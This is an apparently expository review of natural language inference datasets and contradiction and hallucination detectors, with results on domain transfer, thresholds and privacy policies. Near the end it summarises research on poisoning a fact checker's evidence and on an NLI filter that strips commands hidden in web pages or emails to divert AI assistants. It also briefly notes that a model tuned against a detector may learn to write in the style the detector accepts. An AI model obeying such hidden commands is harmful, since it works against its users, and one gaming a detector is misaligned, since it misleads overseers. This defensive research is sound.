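Results from the 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on WANLI also support training on that dataset. The model did well on HANS, and Gupta and colleagues found no large drop in its accuracy on the hard part of SNLI or on SNLI's counterfactually edited pairs. But its accuracy on WANLI itself was only 78.3%, which left less room for a drop. The model did poorly on Breaking NLI, perhaps partly because WANLI has relatively few contradictions and Breaking NLI consists mostly of them.

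Adding WANLI to ANLI as training data seems to work well. RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 80.6% on HANS, and adding WANLI raised this to 88.6%. Its accuracy on ANLI also rose slightly, from 55.2% to 56.6%.

Mixing datasets also helps a model stay accurate on the data it learned first. When Boufouss and colleagues trained their graph-based SNLI model further on ANLI, its SNLI accuracy fell from 89.2% to 78.2%. Including SNLI pairs in the second stage kept it at 88.7%. But starting with another 600,000 pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER improved ANLI accuracy by less than a point on average. That model can't represent dates or comparisons properly, so a model that reads full sentences might benefit more from the extra data.

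### Implied entailment

A dataset can also leave out a whole kind of inference. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit entailments, which follow from the words and grammar of the premise, from implied ones, which take a further step such as using world knowledge. If Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies, "I am too tired," the explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be tired, and the implied one is that she would rather not go.

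The paper that introduced the INLI dataset estimates that implied entailments make up only 3.7% of the entailments in MultiNLI, 5.5% in WANLI, 9.3% in SNLI and 15.7% in ANLI. INLI was therefore built with 10,000 premises and four hypotheses for each: one implied, one explicit, one neutral and one contradictory. Google's Gemini-Pro wrote them from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. In a sample of 200 pairs, most annotators agreed with the intended label for 93.5% of the pairs.

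The 11-billion-parameter T5 recognised INLI's explicit entailments easily, whichever older dataset it had trained on, but not the implied ones:

| Training data | Explicit entailments | Implied entailments |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MultiNLI | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| WANLI | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| ANLI | 98.3% | 71.4% |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that most of these models can't infer what a text implies. But part of the gap may come from the labelling rules instead. SNLI's workers wrote entailments that had to be definitely true. Sophie could be tired and still want to go, so a model that labels her reluctance neutral is correct under that rule.

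The difference also matters for contradictions. INLI labels "Sophie is excited to attend the party" a contradiction, though it conflicts only with what she implied. A stricter detector would label it "neutral" and miss the contradiction, while one trained on INLI might wrongly flag such sentences when only explicit claims matter.

A model can learn the new rule and stay about as accurate on older datasets. After training on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI together, T5 scored 77.8% on a three-label version of INLI. Further training on INLI raised this to 90.9% and changed accuracy on the four older datasets by at most 1.3 points.

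Even within INLI, however, the kind of text matters. A T5 trained on its conversations scored 96.5% on new conversations but only 69.5% on descriptions of social situations, although the same generator produced both parts under the same four labels. Training on one of the two collections of social situations gave 79.5% on the other, and adding all the conversations to the training data raised that only to 80.4%.

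## Contradiction detectors moved to new kinds of text

The tests described so far give a model texts that are already paired. A detector that checks a summary or a chatbot's reply has to pair the texts itself and then turn the model's labels into a decision, and both steps add errors. The texts may also be quite different from the photo captions and Wikipedia passages that many NLI models were trained on.

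### From classifier to detector

A typical detector works in five steps:

1. It splits the text under test into sentences or smaller claims.
2. It pairs each claim with evidence, such as passages from the source document.
3. An NLI model scores each pair.
4. A rule combines the scores into one score for the whole text.
5. The detector flags the text if that score passes a threshold.

Many detectors use 1 − P(entailment) as the score. They therefore can't tell the user whether a claim is false or merely unsupported.

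In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI on HaluEval, a benchmark of answers, dialogue replies and summaries. HaluEval includes plausible but false or unsupported versions of these texts (hallucinations) written by ChatGPT. The model detected hallucinations better in answers, with an AUROC of 0.795, than in summaries, where it scored 0.567. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random faithful text, so guessing gives 0.5.

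The model had read only the first 800 characters of each source document, and the median document has 3,458. Doubling the limit raised AUROC to 0.629. Doubling it again lowered the figure to 0.577, because many of the inputs then exceeded the length for which the model was built. Faujdar and Kadvani then cut each document into chunks and compared every summary sentence with every chunk:

score(summary) = average over sentences of [ max over chunks of P(entailment) ]

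This raised AUROC to 0.683 but needed about 20 times as many model calls, or roughly five seconds per summary on a laptop.

Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average gave 0.633. The average ranked the summaries better, probably because the lowest score makes the whole verdict depend on the model's worst mistake. The lowest score still seems better for catching a single false detail, which an average can hide. If a summary's three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65, the same as for a loosely worded but faithful summary with scores of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70.

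### How combining verdicts creates errors

Under a stricter, logical rule, the premise entails a text only if it entails every claim in it, and contradicts the text if it contradicts any claim. Otherwise the text is neutral. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tested this rule by splitting SNLI's test hypotheses into single claims. In one example, the premise has some men reading and talking in a courtyard, while the hypothesis has them throwing books and talking there. Only the claim about throwing books is false, so the detector can point the user to that claim.

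Nearly nine in ten of the hypotheses contained only one fact, so the rule hardly affected overall accuracy. On the 149 hypotheses with three facts it mattered a lot. The percentages that Huang reports for a small DeBERTa model correspond to these counts:

| How the model reached a verdict | Entailments recognised (of 29) | Contradictions found (of 44) | False contradiction alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
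| Whole sentence at once | 20 | 41 | 5 | 89.3% |
| Strict rule | 6 | 44 | 18 | 77.9% |
| Adding up the facts' probabilities | 13 | 38 | 6 | 82.6% |

The strict rule found every contradiction, but a wrong verdict on one fact is enough to cause a false alarm. Adding up the probabilities reduces the effect of such mistakes, but confident "entailment" predictions on two facts can then outweigh a contradiction on the third.

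Part of the problem is that errors add up when a model must recognise every fact. If it recognises each entailed fact 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise all three facts in 73% of cases, and all 20 claims of a long answer in only 12%. But 6 of 29 is 21%, which would mean recognising each fact 59% of the time. Facts may be harder to judge outside their sentence, or the splitting may have added details that the premise doesn't support.

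Huang also built training data from single facts. In his main comparison, training on it raised the same model's accuracy on three-fact hypotheses from 76.5% to 86.6%, still below the 89.3% for classifying the whole sentence at once. (His breakdown by label gives 82.6%, as in the table, for what seems to be the same model.) A language model wrote many of the contradictions by minimally editing entailed facts. Both examples in its prompt just put "no" at the start of the sentence, so the data may also strengthen the old negation shortcut, even though minimal edits seem ideal for subtle contradictions.

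### When contradictions become rare

Suppose a developer chooses a threshold on test data in which half the texts contain a contradiction. The detector finds 95% of the contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of the other texts. In use, only 2% of texts contain a contradiction. The table shows the results for 10,000 of these texts. The last row uses a higher threshold, assumed to find 70% of contradictions and wrongly flag 0.2% of other texts.

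| Setting | Contradictions | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 0.95 |
| In use, same threshold | 200 | 190 | 490 | 28% | 0.43 |
| In use, higher threshold | 200 | 140 | 20 | 88% | 0.78 |

With the old threshold, the detector makes 500 mistakes in use, while never flagging anything would cause only 200. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how many texts of each kind there are, so it is the same in all three rows.

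If the detector's scores are accurate probabilities on the test data, the developer can calculate a new threshold from the change in odds:

new odds = old odds × (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.50 / 0.50) = old odds / 49

At a score of 0.90, the odds of a contradiction are 9 to 1 on the test data but 9 to 49 in use, a probability of about 16%. In use, a contradiction is more likely than not only when the score is above 0.98. This calculation assumes that the contradictions and the harmless texts are like those in the test data apart from how common they are, which is often untrue in a new domain.

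Developers can easily overlook this problem. Faujdar and Kadvani, for example, chose the threshold that maximised recall minus the false alarm rate, a common criterion that ignores how rare contradictions are. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small language models on three kinds of question and found that the rate of hallucinated answers was 37 times higher for one kind than for another. The exact ratio means little, because there were only 200 answers of each kind and the lowest rate can represent at most five hallucinations. Even so, a single threshold is unlikely to suit both kinds of question.

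### From ChatGPT's errors to biomedical claims

Moving a detector to a new domain can hurt its performance more than a badly placed threshold does. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa on 21,000 HaluEval examples. The model reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977 on 4,500 other HaluEval examples, while a version trained only on MultiNLI reached an AUROC of 0.650.

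They then applied the detector to SciFact, a set of biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts that either supports or contradicts them. F1 fell to 0.517 and AUROC to 0.515. For comparison, they trained three models on 484 SciFact pairs. One was PubMedBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical papers. The test set has only 106 pairs, and the reported scores fit these counts:

| Model | AUROC | Contradictions found (of 37) | False alarms (of 69 supported claims) |
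|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on HaluEval | 0.515 | 37 | 69 |
| DeBERTa, trained on SciFact | 0.582 | 20 | 25 |
| DeBERTa, trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.610 | 32 | 51 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on SciFact | 0.808 | 21 | 9 |

The HaluEval detector apparently flagged every claim, since its F1 of 0.517 is what any detector would get by doing so when 35% of claims are contradictions. No other threshold would have made it useful, because an AUROC of 0.515 means that its scores barely separate contradicted claims from supported ones.

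PubMedBERT did much better but still missed 16 of the 37 contradictions. With so few examples, its AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.09. Its lead is probably real, but the difference between the two DeBERTa models, 0.582 and 0.610, is too small to be evidence that training on HaluEval first helped. Both DeBERTa models were also less accurate than never flagging anything, which would be right 65% of the time.

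Chundru and Biswas conclude that pretraining on text from the right domain matters most. That is plausible, but DeBERTa may simply have had too little data. In another experiment, it learned almost nothing from 2,100 HaluEval examples, more than four times the number of SciFact pairs. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of biomedical pretraining.

### Finding errors without the evidence

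Chundru and Biswas also removed the source text from HaluEval and retested the detector. Its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries and from 0.82 to 0.79 on dialogue, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. They read the overall fall, from 0.91 to 0.82, as confirmation that the detector reasons about entailment instead of using surface patterns.

For summaries, this reading is reasonable. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, and without the source the detector did not do much better than that. For question answering, the result suggests the opposite, since a model can't compare an answer with a passage it doesn't have. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers often contain names or numbers that are implausible given the question alone. If so, the detector would still miss a wrong but plausible date, which it could catch only by checking the source.

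Faujdar and Kadvani's results suggest an even simpler cue, which is word overlap with the source. They also scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It had an AUROC of 0.817 on HaluEval's answers, slightly better than the NLI model's 0.795, and answers with *more* overlap were more likely to be hallucinations. Correct answers are often just a name or a number, while ChatGPT's hallucinated answers seem more often to be full sentences, which share more words with the passage. A model that learned this cue from HaluEval would have learned nothing useful for SciFact.

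The same weakness casts doubt on another of Chundru and Biswas's results. They trained a small language model to prefer HaluEval's faithful answers to its hallucinated ones, and the share of its answers that the detector flagged fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. As they acknowledge, the language model and the detector learned from the same pairs of answers. The language model may therefore have become more accurate or learned to write in the style the detector accepts.

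### Dialogue and law

A contradiction in dialogue is often between two statements the same speaker made several turns apart. In 2021, Nie, Williamson and colleagues introduced DECODE, a dataset of conversations in which people deliberately wrote such contradictions. Models trained on it detected them better than models trained on earlier NLI data, including data made from dialogue. Models that compared the last turn with each earlier turn separately also transferred better to conversations with real chatbots than models that read the whole dialogue at once. Splitting the text may have helped here because a dialogue already comes in natural units.

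On HaluEval's dialogue replies, the off-the-shelf model that Faujdar and Kadvani used had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.944 for Chundru and Biswas's fine-tuned model. Training on data from the target domain raises the score, but the fine-tuned model's score fell only slightly without the evidence, which suggests that some of the gain comes from recognizing ChatGPT's writing style.

Legal text is also difficult. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) reports that a large DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 66.34% on the 2023 COLIEE competition's statute law task, which is to decide whether articles of law entail a statement. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, and models trained this way usually score around 90% on ordinary NLI pairs.

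### Promises and practices in privacy policies

Brackin's own study searched website privacy policies for promises that the same policy contradicts elsewhere. Three language models broke 123 policies into short statements, and a program paired each promise with the practices the policy describes. Filters for topic, actor and similarity cut 95,585 pairs to 3,965. An NLI model flagged 704 of those as contradictions. A panel of three language models then judged 293 flagged pairs, including 30 left over from an earlier run, and confirmed 32 (11%) in 15 policies. In a second collection of 115 policies from 2015, the panel confirmed 79 of 663 pairs.

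In one confirmed case, the productivity company Notion promises not to disclose user information for advertising other companies' products through its services. Elsewhere in its policy, it describes passing online identifiers to third parties through advertising services.

The NLI model was the same publicly available DeBERTa that scored 92.4% on SNLI in Huang's tests. Nine in ten of its flags were wrong here partly because real contradictions are rare among the pairs. If the panel's 11% held for all 704 flagged pairs, about 77 would be real, and the model would have wrongly flagged about 16% of the non-contradictory pairs. Even if it had wrongly flagged only 5% of them, false alarms would outnumber real contradictions by more than two to one.

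Brackin also defines contradiction differently from SNLI. He includes pairs in which the promise and the practice could both be true, but the practice undermines the impression the promise creates. An NLI model trained on captions has no examples of this kind of contradiction. The panel received several rules for excluding harmless pairs, such as those about different products.

The panel's verdicts are uncertain, since no privacy lawyers checked them and the same three language models had extracted the statements. When Brackin repeated the study with different models for both extraction and judging, the panel found contradictions in 13.0% of the 2026 policies, compared with 12.2% before. The rate is therefore fairly stable, but different language models could make the same mistakes.

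### Contradictions inside long documents

When a document contradicts itself, there is no separate premise, so a detector has to find both of the conflicting statements. ContraDoc, a 2024 dataset by Li, Raheja and Kumar, has 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 consistent ones. The inconsistent documents average 38 sentences, and a document of that length has 703 sentence pairs. An NLI model that wrongly flagged 1% of pairs would raise about seven false alarms per document, and a rule that flags a document if the model flags any pair would flag nearly every consistent document.

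A large language model can read the whole document at once instead. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, this way. They argue that a correct "yes" is of little use if the model can't show where the contradiction is, and they measure the two abilities together:

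share of contradictions located = share of inconsistent documents flagged × share of those in which the model names the right sentence

A model that flags 80% of the inconsistent documents and picks out the right sentence in 70% of those locates only 56% of the contradictions. A model could raise that 70% to 100% by picking out every sentence, so Tan and colleagues also measure what share of the picked sentences is correct.

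Their method removes the sentences that the model flags, prompts it again with the shortened document, and repeats this until the model finds nothing more. A final prompt then tells the model to keep only the sentences that are truly inconsistent. Overall, this located evidence better than prompting once, taking a vote among several answers or having the model review its own answer. But no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction.

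### Mixed training data and errors made to order

Factual-consistency detectors check whether a source supports a text. Developers have tried to avoid training them too narrowly by mixing different kinds of data. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, paraphrase and question answering. MiniCheck (2024) was trained on ordinary NLI data and on factual errors that GPT-4 had written to be hard to spot. TRUE, a 2022 benchmark, combines 11 datasets into a common test for such detectors. Large NLI models were among the strongest methods on it.

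*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested MiniCheck on a harder version of the task, in which the detector has to catch an error before the sentence is complete. For example, if a model writing a summary gets a goalkeeper's first name wrong, the detector should flag the error as soon as the name appears. Some of the test errors came from SummEdits, in which a language model made small changes to correct summaries, such as swapping a name or adding a negation. The others came from RAGTruth, in which people marked errors that language models had made without being asked to.

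| Detector | F1, edited summaries | F1, unprompted errors |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| Harary's detector before training on unfinished sentences | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| The same detector after that training | 78.1 | 47.6 |

MiniCheck's far lower score on unprompted errors may come largely from a difference in how common errors are in the two sets. Harary and colleagues built the edited set so that half its texts contain errors, which means that flagging every text would give an F1 of about 67. Errors are probably much rarer in the unprompted set. A detector that finds 73% of errors and wrongly flags 27% of correct texts has an F1 of 73 when half the texts contain errors, but only 35 when a tenth do.

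Comparing detectors on the same set avoids this problem. The extra training used errors that language models had made unprompted and subtle errors that GPT-4 had written for the purpose. It added 20 points on unprompted errors and 8 on edited summaries. The new detector was also better on complete sentences, so part of the benefit probably came from the choice of errors and not just from practice with unfinished text.

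*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that machine-made contradictions look unnatural. Teo and colleagues had language models insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 published AI papers to test whether automated reviewers would notice them. When people rated 50 of them, they judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Teo and colleagues warn that such errors may be easier to recognise than genuine ones. A reviewer could notice that a paragraph reads oddly without realising that it conflicts with a result ten pages earlier.

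They also mapped how each statement supports the paper's main claims. The automated reviewers caught fewer contradictions in statements further from a main claim. A high overall detection rate can therefore hide poor results on minor details, where many subtle contradictions occur.

### When someone tampers with the text

An attacker who can change the evidence can change an NLI model's verdict. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested a fact checker with fluent but false sentences making up 3% to 7% of its evidence collection. On LIAR-RAW, a dataset with six grades of truthfulness, F1 fell by up to 47%, from 0.28 to 0.15. On RAWFC, which has three grades, the largest loss was 15%. These figures come from single runs, and the baseline on LIAR-RAW was low.

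The false sentences were in the training evidence but not the test evidence. The loss therefore shows that contaminated training data can permanently damage a fact checker, but not how often one trained on clean data would be misled by a false source.

Their defence discards retrieved sentences that don't fit with the others in meaning or vocabulary. It caught 70% to 86% of the false sentences and restored 73% to 80% of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW, and it did almost no harm when the evidence was clean. The defence depends on most of the retrieved evidence being genuine. It would tend to flag a single accurate source that contradicts many mistaken ones, which is a drawback for a system meant to find contradictions.

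NLI models can also help protect AI assistants from commands hidden in web pages or emails to divert them from the user's request. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses an NLI model to compare each sentence of the retrieved text with the user's instruction. The filter removes sentences that conflict with the instruction, along with closely related neighbours. On one benchmark, the hidden commands then succeeded in at most 1.9% of cases, and attacks adapted to the filter succeeded in at most 2.4%. In computer code, the commands succeeded in 15.0% of cases, compared with 36.5% under the next best defence.

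The filter compares each sentence's contradiction score with the rest of the document instead of using a fixed threshold. Datta and colleagues give the example of a manual whose sentences score about 0.02 and a hidden command that scores 0.20. A threshold of 0.50 would miss the command, but its score stands out from the others. The drawback is that the filter always removes at least one sentence, because every document has a most unusual one. On harmless inputs, this lowered the assistants' rate of completing the user's task by about 4 points on average.

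### What adaptation achieves

When a detector does badly on new text, the developer first needs to know whether its scores still rank contradictions above other texts. If they do, recalibration may be enough. Chundru and Biswas softened their detector's overconfident scores with a temperature of 1.69, chosen on validation data, which left accuracy, F1 and AUROC unchanged. This kind of recalibration helps a developer set a sensible threshold, but it could not have helped Chundru and Biswas's HaluEval detector on SciFact, because the detector's ranking there was close to random.

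Moving the threshold also takes labelled data from the new domain. Faujdar and Kadvani used 1,000 examples per task, about half of them hallucinations. If only 2% of texts contain a contradiction, 1,000 random examples would include about 20 contradictions, too few to estimate recall well.

If the ranking is poor, the detector needs new training. Chundru and Biswas conclude from HaluEval that about 5,000 labelled examples are enough for a usable detector, but their own results suggest that this is optimistic:

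| HaluEval training examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.01 |
| 5,300 | 0.70 |
| 10,500 | 0.82 |
| 21,000 | 0.95 |

An F1 of 0.70 is barely better than the 0.67 from flagging everything, so 10,000 examples is a safer estimate for this model and dataset. The number needed depends heavily on the starting model, since PubMedBERT reached an AUROC of 0.808 on SciFact with 484 examples. A team with little labelled data should probably look for a model pretrained on similar text before paying for thousands of labels.

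Detectors that use a language model's internal activity instead of comparing texts also need training data from the subject they will be used on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 when such detectors were trained and tested on the same subject, but 0.563 when they were tested on a different one.

The remaining option is to replace the classifier with a large language model, which can apply a written definition of contradiction without retraining. Small models may do this poorly. In Cherif's tests, which used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using a language model as a judge was one of three methods that gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. The best method tested had an AUROC of only 0.688.

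Brackin's combination of an NLI model and a panel of larger models keeps costs low but misses some contradictions. Processing all 123 policies cost about $8, because the panel checked only 293 pairs. The panel can reject the NLI model's false alarms, but it can't catch a contradiction that never reaches it. When Brackin dropped the rule that a promise and a practice must be similar in wording to reach the panel, the share of 2026 policies with a confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. His pilot tests suggest that the NLI model also missed some pairs that the panel would have confirmed.
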